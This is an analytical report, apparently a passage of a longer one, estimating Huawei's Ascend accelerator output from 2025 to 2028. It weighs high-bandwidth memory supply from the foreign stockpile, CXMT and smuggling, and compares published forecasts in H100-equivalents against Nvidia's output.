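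Serving a model to users has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator reads the whole prompt at once and reuses each parameter on thousands of tokens. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each token. A 950DT decoding for a single user would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Serving many users together helps because each fetch of the parameters then serves all of them, but each conversation also has its own cache of intermediate results, which the accelerator has to reread for every token.

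Training falls between the two. Like prefill, it processes a lot of text in parallel, so it reuses each parameter many times. But it also has to store every layer's intermediate results until it has calculated the corrections, and keep running averages for adjusting each parameter. Reading and updating all this data moves many bytes for very little arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning needs still more memory bandwidth. In this part of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts score. It generates those attempts by decoding, so the more of a training run a developer devotes to reinforcement learning, the more the run depends on fast memory.

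Poorly made HBM would also slow training runs. Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centres, and a run on tens of thousands of accelerators has to recover from every such failure.

### The foreign stockpile

The US government announced its HBM controls in December 2024 and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, according to SemiAnalysis. It had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips and had memory to sell. Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks in all, and other sources brought China's total to about 13 million.

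Epoch AI estimates how much of this high-bandwidth memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack holds 16 GB, that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and that a fifth of all packages failed in assembly, making their memory unusable.

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stockpile in China | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's 80% share | 10.4 million |
| Spent on 300,000 910Bs, with 4 stacks each | 1.5 million |
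| Spent on 610,000 910Cs, with 8 stacks each | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At eight stacks per unit and with the same packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. The total is the 430,000 units mentioned in the previous section.

The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks, it had enough left for 150,000 units. At 90%, it had enough for 410,000. With the 75% packaging yield that industry sources gave CSIS in early 2025, the result is 215,000 units.

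SemiAnalysis calculated that 13 million HBM stacks would make 1.6 million 910Cs, not counting packaging losses. If a fifth of the packages fail, the number falls to 1.3 million. SemiAnalysis also expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock will last into 2026 but run out before 2027.

The leftover memory is mostly HBM2E, an older generation that Huawei can use to make more 910Cs but not newer chips such as the 950DT. The 950DT has only four places for memory, and each needs a faster stack of at least 24 GB.

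### CXMT's planned output

Epoch AI takes its forecast of Chinese HBM from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026), by Wang, Xie and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis. The documents CXMT filed for its stock market listing show that about 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory. Wang, Xie and Patel concluded from these documents that HBM got only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 monthly wafer starts at the end of that year.

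| Year | CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month at year end | Share of all its wafers | HBM wafers behind the year's finished accelerators | Huawei's assumed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 2% | | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 9% | about 100,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13% | about 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | about 725,000 | 65% |

The fourth column assumes steady growth between the year-end figures and, following Epoch AI, a five-month delay from wafer to accelerator. Accelerators finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was starting far fewer than 30,000 a month. Epoch AI says that without its timing assumptions, its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM would be four times as high.

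Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a higher estimate, with CXMT moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3 and mass production by the end of 2026. Wang and colleagues don't expect CXMT to reach that number until after 2027. Their estimate is better supported because it fits CXMT's own accounts.

XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan, makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and SJSemi, another Chinese firm, packages them. Both are on a US blacklist that restricts what equipment they can buy, and in August 2025 they were still producing at research scale. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output.

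Huawei's share of CXMT's output is also an assumption. Epoch AI lowers it each year because Cambricon, Alibaba and others are expanding their own chip production. Even with a falling share, the extra wafers alone increase Huawei's supply about sixfold between 2026 and 2028.

### What CXMT had achieved by late 2026

CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and, as of late October, expected to begin limited production within two months, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Reuters' two anonymous sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

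That yield is close to what Epoch AI's forecast requires. The forecast for 2026 includes 240,000 950DT chips, each with 96 GB of memory in four stacks of eight dies. With packaging losses, Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks. After allowing for XMC and other customers, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks, which contain 11 million DRAM dies. At SK Hynix's HBM3 density, a wafer has room for about 400 dies of the right capacity, so 100,000 wafers would hold 40 million dies. About 27% of those dies would have to end up in working stacks.

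The timing fits much less well. A wafer that CXMT starts in November 2026 will not be in a finished accelerator until about April 2027. Earlier in the year, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, reported that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. In August, The Information's sources said that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities and would expand in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese company had HBM in volume.

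Huawei's schedule also suggests a late start. In *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, the Chinese business publication 金角财经 (2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the 950DT SuperPoD was still in testing and would ship in volume in late 2026 or early 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 units for 2026 therefore looks too high, unless CXMT has been supplying Huawei with far more HBM than any of these reports suggest.

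SemiAnalysis has been too optimistic about CXMT before. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's via-making capacity to match that of the American memory maker Micron by the end of the year. Ten months later, Wang and colleagues estimated that the capacity had reached only 5,000 wafers a month. If the schedule in the table slips by six months, the supply of HBM wafers for Huawei's 2027 accelerators falls by about 40%, and the supply for its 2028 accelerators falls by about a quarter.

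CXMT could also do better than forecast. Raising its yield from 25% to 50% would double its output from the same number of wafers, and it has already sent customers a second version of its HBM3E with changes meant to improve yield. It could also switch more wafers to HBM, but it would earn less, because ordinary memory is so scarce that it currently has higher margins than HBM. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. Wang and colleagues already assume that the government will push CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would. Stronger pressure would raise output further, once CXMT had the tools to make vias.

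Huawei may have trouble getting 75% of this memory because its competitors clearly want it too. The Information named two companies testing CXMT's HBM3E, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Huawei may well be testing it also, and Borecraft reports that Huawei has samples of the HBM3.

The memory may also be slower than Huawei needs. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte a second from each of its four stacks to reach 4 terabytes a second, but standard HBM3 provides about 0.8. With memory of that speed, the 950DT would have a bandwidth of about 3.3 terabytes a second, still twice that of the 950PR.

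Huawei announced the 950DT with 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which requires twelve-high stacks. Epoch AI assumes the 96 GB version because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-high stacks. If Huawei built only the larger version, the same number of DRAM dies would supply a third fewer chips.

### The 950PR's slower memory

Huawei avoids the HBM shortage in the 950PR by not using HBM, at least as other companies define it. Huawei calls the chip's memory in-house HBM but hasn't said how it is made, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory is too far from the compute dies to be HBM, and its low bandwidth is also consistent with Epoch AI's view. The memory could also be a custom design from CXMT.

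Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, where slow memory matters least. How much the slow memory would hurt training depends on the kind of training. The 950PR must do 625 operations per byte read from memory to run at full speed, two and a half times as many as the 950DT. The H100, which developers use to train large models, needs about 590 in FP8. For the big matrix calculations that make up most of the work of training on text, the 950PR is therefore about as well balanced as an H100, though only half as fast. It has 128 GB of memory, more than the smaller 950DT.

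The disadvantage is much greater in reinforcement learning. Decoding speed depends mostly on bandwidth, so a 950PR would generate a model's attempts at about 40% of the speed of a 950DT. A developer could instead generate the attempts on accelerators with faster memory and use 950PRs to update the model, though this would put more demands on the network and on Huawei's software. SemiAnalysis's view that low bandwidth makes LPDDR and similar memory unsuitable for leading language models therefore seems too strong for training as a whole.

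### Illicit imports

Huawei can also get HBM by smuggling. Epoch AI estimates the amount from the financial accounts of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products. Patel and colleagues linked both to the shipping of HBM attached to processors, described earlier. Epoch AI treats any revenue above the distributors' normal level as smuggled HBM, converts it into gigabytes at $15 each and assigns 80% to Huawei. For 2026, this comes to enough HBM for 80,000 units of the 950DT. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says it should be read as a scenario.

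The method implies sales of about $450 million in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. Both the revenue and the price are doubtful. The distributors may have had a good month for other reasons, and SemiAnalysis believed by September 2025 that this route had closed. Illicit HBM typically costs Chinese buyers several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The estimate could stand if middlemen added the markup later, but if the distributors themselves charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent only a third as much memory.

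The method also misses memory obtained by any other route. As described earlier, Huawei's next flagship will reportedly run largely on South Korean memory, which suggests that Huawei expects to obtain much more than 80,000 units' worth.

In Epoch AI's scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion. It would be about thirteen times the 2024 stockpile and, based on Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's share of the market, roughly 40% of the world's HBM in 2028. Nobody could hide purchases on that scale from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make nearly all HBM.

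A smaller amount of smuggled memory, equal to Huawei's domestic supply, would still roughly double its 2028 output and would cost about $4 billion at the same price. That is around ten times what Epoch AI's method attributes to Huawei for 2025. Smuggling that much would be difficult, but it is much more plausible than the tenfold case. It would hardly change Huawei's position relative to Nvidia.

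### Whether memory is really the limit

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim that memory is the limit. In September 2025 it calculated that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The first number is generous, because at about 14 good dies per wafer it would take all of SMIC's expected advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. If capacity is instead 20,000 wafers a month, the lower estimate, and phones use 8,000 of them, Huawei could make about a million 910Cs, which is still more than three times as many as Chinese HBM would allow.

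Decisions by people with money or policy at stake also suggest that HBM is scarce. SemiAnalysis reports that China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. CXMT is starting HBM production at a yield of 20% to 30%, which makes sense only if its customers are desperate. These decisions are valuable evidence because the published forecasts are not independent. Epoch AI takes both its stockpile figure and its CXMT forecast from SemiAnalysis.

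Prices also suggest that HBM is scarce. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months. A 950PR, which has the same compute dies, cost a little over 80,000 yuan. The memory presumably accounts for most of the difference, either because it costs Huawei more or because buyers will pay more for the extra bandwidth.

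The 950PR contains no scarce HBM, but its price had risen by about 30% since January, more than the 910C's. Ordinary memory had also become more expensive, and buyers who couldn't get a 950DT may have bought a 950PR instead. A shortage of compute dies would also raise its price.

Huawei's executives have complained about the supply of compute dies. Yu Chengdong told journalists on 29 September that China's advanced chipmaking capacity couldn't keep up with demand and that Ascend shares that capacity with Huawei's phones, according to 金角财经. Xu said that the 950PR was on sale but that volumes were still small. If HBM were Huawei's only problem, the 950PR should have been plentiful. Cambricon seems to be in a similar position. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, SMIC's capacity and yields will decide Cambricon's output, and memory is a further difficulty.

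Both accounts can be right, because they concern different products. The supply of HBM limits production of the accelerators that need it, which are the ones Huawei intends for training. The supply of SMIC wafers, packaging or LPDDR may limit production of the 950PR. The HBM shortage matters more for the size of training runs, unless developers start training on large numbers of 950PRs.

If CXMT succeeds, compute dies could become the limit for HBM-based accelerators too. CXMT's extra wafers would raise Huawei's HBM supply about sixfold between 2026 and 2028, or about eighteenfold if CXMT's yield also rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%. Using that much HBM in 950DTs would take around 18,000 SMIC wafers a month, but the low estimate of SMIC's capacity leaves only 12,000 after phone chips. Under SemiAnalysis's much higher estimate, SMIC could still supply enough.

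Packaging is harder to assess. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, packaging failures have already destroyed about 1.5 million HBM stacks from the stockpile, enough for 150,000 more 910Cs. Packaging could also limit China's own HBM production. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that even if CXMT makes suitable DRAM dies, China may lack the capacity to stack and package them.

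Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit through 2028 and says that if logic or packaging runs out first, its figures still hold as upper bounds on domestic output. A shortage of either could only reduce the number of accelerators. The bound depends on the memory forecast, however. Better yields at CXMT or a larger share for Huawei would raise it, a further delay at CXMT would lower it, and smuggled HBM would allow output above it.

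## How many accelerators China makes and why estimates differ

Published figures for Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 chips to a million. Some are for dies and others for finished accelerators, and some include foreign parts Huawei had stockpiled while others cover only what Chinese factories could make. Adjusted for these differences, most estimates agree that Huawei shipped about 800,000 accelerators that year. They differ much more on how much computing power those accelerators contained and on what Huawei will make once its stock of foreign memory runs out.

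### Where the figures come from

The lowest estimate comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Six months later, the White House reportedly considered much higher estimates when it decided to allow H200 sales. In those estimates, Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to a news report cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) to the Commerce Secretary.

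Nvidia also gave the government high figures, in a 2025 report that The Wire China has reviewed. The report collected estimates from CSIS, SemiAnalysis and banks such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, with no modelling by Nvidia itself, so it isn't separate evidence. Nvidia was arguing that Huawei would take over the market if Nvidia stayed shut out of China, which gave it a reason to pick the higher numbers.

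News reports based on anonymous sources describe what Huawei plans to make. The most detailed is a Bloomberg story from September 2025, which Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Its totals include dies that Huawei already had in storage.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI build their estimates from the supply of dies and memory. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took a simpler approach. He based his median case on the upper end of public estimates and doubled it for his high case. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by the brokerage Mizuho Securities.

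*Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026) uses 2025 shipment data from the market research firm IDC, which Reuters reviewed. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gives a forecast for all Chinese makers combined. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that is expressed in units of Nvidia's B300.

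| Who and when | Method | What the number counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, May 2025, in TechNode | Broker's forecast | Huawei accelerators shipped | – | 700,000 | – | – | – |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025, in Bloomberg Law | Government assessment | Huawei's production capacity | – | 200,000 at most | – | – | – |
| Nvidia, 2025, in The Wire China | Collection of others' estimates | Huawei accelerators sold (2027: 910Bs made by SMIC) | 200,000–450,000 | 1 million | – | several million | – |
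| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Supply-chain model | Huawei accelerators shipped | 507,000 | 805,000 | – | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | Model of CXMT's output | 910Cs possible with Chinese HBM alone | – | – | 250,000–300,000 | – | – |
| Bloomberg, September 2025, in Gulf News | Sources who know Huawei's plans | Dies | – | up to 1 million | up to 1.6 million | – | – |
| Bloomberg, September 2025, in Gulf News | Same sources | 910Cs | – | about 300,000 | 600,000 | – | – |
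| White House, December 2025, cited by the House Select Committee on China | Unknown | 910C production capacity | – | – | "a few million" | – | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Median case | Huawei accelerators made | – | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | High case | Huawei accelerators made | – | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | – |
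| IDC, by April 2026, in Khaleej Times | Shipment tracking | Huawei accelerators shipped | – | 812,000 | – | – | – |
| DIGITIMES, April 2026 | Market forecast | High-end accelerators from all Chinese makers | – | about 900,000 | 2.12 million | – | – |
| Institute for Progress, by June 2026, in Feith | Think-tank estimate | Huawei output in B300-equivalents | – | – | 62,000–160,000 | – | – |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | Report of Huawei's expectation | Huawei accelerators shipped | – | – | 1.5 million | – | – |
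| Epoch AI, 2026 | Model of memory supply | Huawei accelerators made | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Same model | H100-equivalents | – | – | 880,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Same model, Chinese HBM alone | H100-equivalents | – | – | about 120,000 | – | just under 1 million |

### 200,000 or 800,000 in 2025

IDC's figure of 812,000 is the best evidence for 2025 because IDC counted shipments after the year had ended. It is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's September forecast. If Kessler meant all Ascend accelerators, his estimate was too low by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis said at the time that it was "significantly off the mark".

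Kessler may have been counting only accelerators with dies made in China, which would leave out everything Huawei built from its TSMC stock. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that Huawei's "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". Two hundred thousand 910Cs contain 400,000 dies, which SMIC could make from about 2,400 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer. The 910Cs that were opened all contained TSMC dies, which is consistent with domestic production this low. If Kessler meant this, Huawei could have shipped 812,000 accelerators in a year when China could make dies for only 200,000.

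SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for about seven times Kessler's number of accelerators. Different units don't explain this gap, and it matters for later years, when the TSMC dies are gone.

Other differences come from copying errors. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate that Huawei would finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis's article gives 805,000 for 2025, and its estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and applies only if Huawei has no foreign memory. The Council also gives SMIC's 2025 output as 1.5 million dies, but SemiAnalysis's figure is enough dies for about 1.5 million accelerators. McGuire's median case of 400,000 for 2025 was therefore too low from the start. His high case of 800,000, which he described as twice the highest public estimates, turned out to be about right.

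Estimates also differ on which accelerators Huawei made. SemiAnalysis thinks 653,000 of the 805,000 were 910Cs, which contain two dies each, and most of the rest were single-die 910Bs. That would have taken almost 1.5 million dies. Bloomberg's sources put 2025 production at no more than a million dies and about 300,000 910Cs. If Huawei used the full million and put the remaining 400,000 dies into 910Bs, it made 700,000 accelerators, which matches Mizuho's forecast.

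Counting each die as half a 910C, or 0.38 H100-equivalents, SemiAnalysis's mix comes to about 560,000 H100-equivalents and Bloomberg's to 385,000. The two estimates are 15% apart in accelerators and 45% apart in computing power. Epoch AI's figures are close to SemiAnalysis's but not independent of them. A statement by Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, provides a rough check. He said in September 2026 that the company had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If all of them were the 384-chip model, they would contain about 384,000 910Cs. But Wang didn't give their sizes, and Huawei also sells accelerators outside these systems, so his statement is compatible with either estimate.

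SemiAnalysis's estimate of 507,000 accelerators for 2024 is above the range in Nvidia's report. Most of those accelerators were 910Bs, so the year's output was between 195,000 and 290,000 H100-equivalents.

### Dies and accelerators in the 2026 forecasts

Bloomberg's 1.6 million for 2026 is a count of dies, while the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million is a count of accelerators. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 units of a successor with four, for a total of 700,000 accelerators. The Journal's figure is therefore more than twice as high.

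Most of the remaining gap comes from the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million accelerators and which Bloomberg's sources seem to have left out. Without it, Epoch AI's estimate is 750,000 accelerators and Bloomberg's is 700,000. The two are even closer in computing power, at about 500,000 and 510,000 H100-equivalents.

That calculation assumes Bloomberg's four-die successor is the 950DT, as Bloomberg suggests. The 950DT has only two compute dies, but the sources may have also counted dies for input and output. The purported photograph of its sister chip, the 950PR, appears to show such dies beside the compute dies.

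The White House figure of "a few million" 910Cs is much harder to believe. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks of HBM, and China's stockpile of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks, most of which Huawei had already used. A few million makes sense only as an estimate of what China could produce if memory were unlimited.

The two estimates of 1.5 million are only partly independent. The Journal reported Huawei's own expectation, and Epoch AI took half of its total, 750,000 950PRs, from a reported Huawei production target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Huawei planned to ship most of the 950PRs in the second half of 2026. In late September, Huawei's Xu Zhijun said that volumes were still small.

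The $12 billion revenue forecast in that article's title is another reason for doubt. Divided among 1.5 million accelerators, it comes to $8,000 each. But a 950PR cost about $9,000 in January, judging by the price rise that Reuters later reported, and a 950DT costs several times as much. Huawei may have expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million accelerators, to give large discounts, or to keep many for its own data centres, where they would bring in no chip revenue.

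If Huawei makes only half of the planned 950PRs in 2026, and the 950DTs with Chinese memory slip into 2027, as CXMT's progress suggests, Huawei would make about 885,000 accelerators with the computing power of about 570,000 H100s. That is almost exactly what SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2025. On the evidence available in early December, output in 2026 could have grown by more than half or hardly at all.

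### Rebuilding the 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's total is easy to check from its product mix. Each 950 counts as 0.505 H100-equivalents. The 910C's rating is less certain because sources differ. ChinaTalk's figures imply 0.77 H100-equivalents, while TechNode's reported peak of 800 trillion FP16 operations a second implies 0.81.

| Product and source of memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents each | Total H100-equivalents |
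|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C, foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 0.77–0.81 | 330,000–348,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | | 870,000–890,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents is in the middle of this range. Huawei's prefill chip, the 950PR, accounts for 43% of that estimate. Excluding it leaves about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

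A count that leaves out the 950PR entirely would understate how many chips developers could use for training on text. For reinforcement learning, which needs faster memory, 500,000 is a more accurate estimate.

The estimates also depend on the number format used in training. In FP8, a 910C is worth about half of its rating, so the 910Cs would contribute about 170,000 H100-equivalents. All of Huawei's 2026 accelerators would come to roughly 710,000, and those with HBM to 330,000. A developer who trains in FP8 on chips with HBM can therefore use less than two fifths of the headline figure.

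The largest group of accelerators with HBM in the table is the 910Cs built with stockpiled memory. Huawei can't repeat that output in 2027, because hardly any of the stockpile will be left.

### What Chinese memory would allow after 2026

Counting only chips that use Chinese HBM, Epoch AI projects that production will grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 (the 240,000 950DTs in the table) to just under a million in 2028. Huawei's chips should be about twice as fast by then, so each would equal about one H100 and the 2028 total would be about a million accelerators.

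The wafer forecasts in the previous section imply that Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM wafers will be about 3.6 times as large in 2027 as in 2026. If yield and the ratio of arithmetic to memory don't change, that would support roughly 440,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, compared with about 500,000 for Huawei's 2026 accelerators with HBM. This part of Huawei's output could therefore shrink slightly even if CXMT expands on schedule, though higher yields or more smuggled memory could prevent that. SemiAnalysis predicted a sharper fall in 2026, to at most 300,000 accelerators, but it didn't count the 950PR.

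Huawei has published no production target for 2027. Its September 2026 announcement contained only launch dates, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei also admitted it couldn't keep up with demand. Since Huawei already sells everything it makes, bringing a launch forward doesn't necessarily mean it will make more chips.

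The outside figures for 2027 are older. McGuire's median case is 2 million 950s, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, and his high case is 4 million 950s, or about 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's report predicted that SMIC would make several million 910Bs. Three million 910Bs would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to McGuire's median despite the larger number of chips. Neither forecast models the memory supply, so both show what Huawei could make if it found enough memory.

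Epoch AI wrote that Huawei's roadmap included no plans to use non-HBM memory in later chips, but Huawei has since split the 960 into two versions, as it did with the 950. If the 960PR also uses slower memory and is twice as fast as the 950PR, making 750,000 a year would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents. That would nearly double Epoch AI's projected total for 2028, though mostly with chips less suited to reinforcement learning.

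The projection could also be too high if CXMT falls behind schedule. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Epoch AI's median for Nvidia in 2028 is nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, so a twentyfold gap would still allow Huawei almost 5 million. The intervals are therefore much more informative about how Huawei compares with Nvidia than about how many chips a Chinese developer might have.

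Epoch AI gives only a rough scenario of 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for 2030. This scenario requires China to start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM.

### Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and Huawei to make about a quarter as many. The average Nvidia chip in that total has nearly seven times the computing power of the average Ascend. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's roughly 23 million. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share could be as high as 6%.

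McGuire's high case gives similar shares by a different method. The 800,000 910Cs it assumes for 2025 would have 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's output that year, according to The Wire China. The Council on Foreign Relations projects that the share will fall to about 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even though McGuire assumes Huawei's production grows fivefold, to 4 million chips. Huawei replaces the 910C with the weaker 950, so the total computing power of its output grows only a little more than threefold, while Nvidia's chips get much faster. In the median case, the share drops from under 3% to 1%.

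China's share looks far larger when measured in chips than in computing power. DIGITIMES expects Chinese makers to have about 13% of the world market for high-end accelerators in 2026. Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, but its share falls to 3% after adjusting for the chips' speed, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by The Wire China.

The Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 is lower, at about 1% to 2% of American output, but much of the difference may come from the number format used to compare chips. Nvidia's B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second in FP8 and 13,500 trillion in FP4. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents equals about 390,000 B300s in FP8, far above the Institute's range of 62,000 to 160,000. In FP4, with the 910C still limited to FP16, the same Huawei accelerators equal only about 180,000 B300s.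 If the Institute used FP4, the top of its range is close to Epoch AI's estimate. The Institute also compares its estimate with all American production, which includes Google's and AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 would be only about half a percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI attributes this gap of nearly 200 times to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, the memory gap would shrink to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. Huawei's output would rise eightfold over those two years but only double as a percentage of Nvidia's.

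### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei made about half of the Chinese accelerators sold in 2025. According to IDC data reported by Khaleej Times, Chinese companies sold 1.65 million cards that year, while Nvidia sold about 2.2 million and AMD sold 160,000 in the same market. The figures below for the smaller companies are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Maker | Accelerators shipped in China in 2025 |
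|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 |
| Hygon | about 80,000 |
| MetaX | about 65,000 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 |
| Others | about 140,000 |

Most of these chips are much weaker than Huawei's. McGuire rates Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80% of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, which makes it about a quarter of an H100. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI computing power at 80%. Since the other companies sold slightly more accelerators than Huawei, their chips must have averaged about a quarter of an Ascend's computing power.

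DIGITIMES and IDC seem to disagree about 2025 because DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators for cloud data centres. DIGITIMES forecasts 2.12 million of these from Chinese makers in 2026, a rise of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's figure for 2025 is 1.65 million. If nearly all of Huawei's 812,000 accelerators meet DIGITIMES's definition, then fewer than 100,000 of the other companies' cards do.

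For past years, the other makers' chips clearly add to China's total. If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 are again 80% of Chinese output, the whole industry will make about 1.1 million.

Forecasts for different companies can't simply be added together, because the companies compete for the same factories. Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry* describes advanced wafer capacity as reportedly centrally allocated, with Huawei first in line and Cambricon, T-Head, Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX behind it. The House Select Committee on China cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. Cambricon wants to sell 300,000 chips in 2026 according to McGuire, or 500,000 according to the Tom's Hardware report mentioned earlier. Adding either figure to a Huawei forecast that already uses all of SMIC's spare wafers would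 count the same wafers twice.

Memory can be counted twice in the same way, but Epoch AI's projection avoids this by assigning part of CXMT's HBM to Huawei's rivals. In 2028, the rivals' share equals nearly half of what Huawei receives from CXMT and XMC combined. If they used it as effectively as Huawei does, China's total from domestic HBM would be about 1.4 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Giving all the memory to Huawei would produce the same total, but more of that computing power would come from chips that run the same software.

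## Huawei's chip roadmap to 2029 and what it adds to total compute

Huawei plans to double the speed of its Ascend accelerators with every generation until 2029, but China's total output of computing power won't necessarily double with them. Each faster training chip is also due to have more high-bandwidth memory than the 950DT, and memory is Huawei's scarcest component, so it can build fewer of these chips from the same supply. On the specifications announced so far, speed per chip quadruples between 2026 and 2028, but computing power per unit of memory rises to only 1.3 to 2 times its 2026 level.

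### The 2025 roadmap and the 2026 revision

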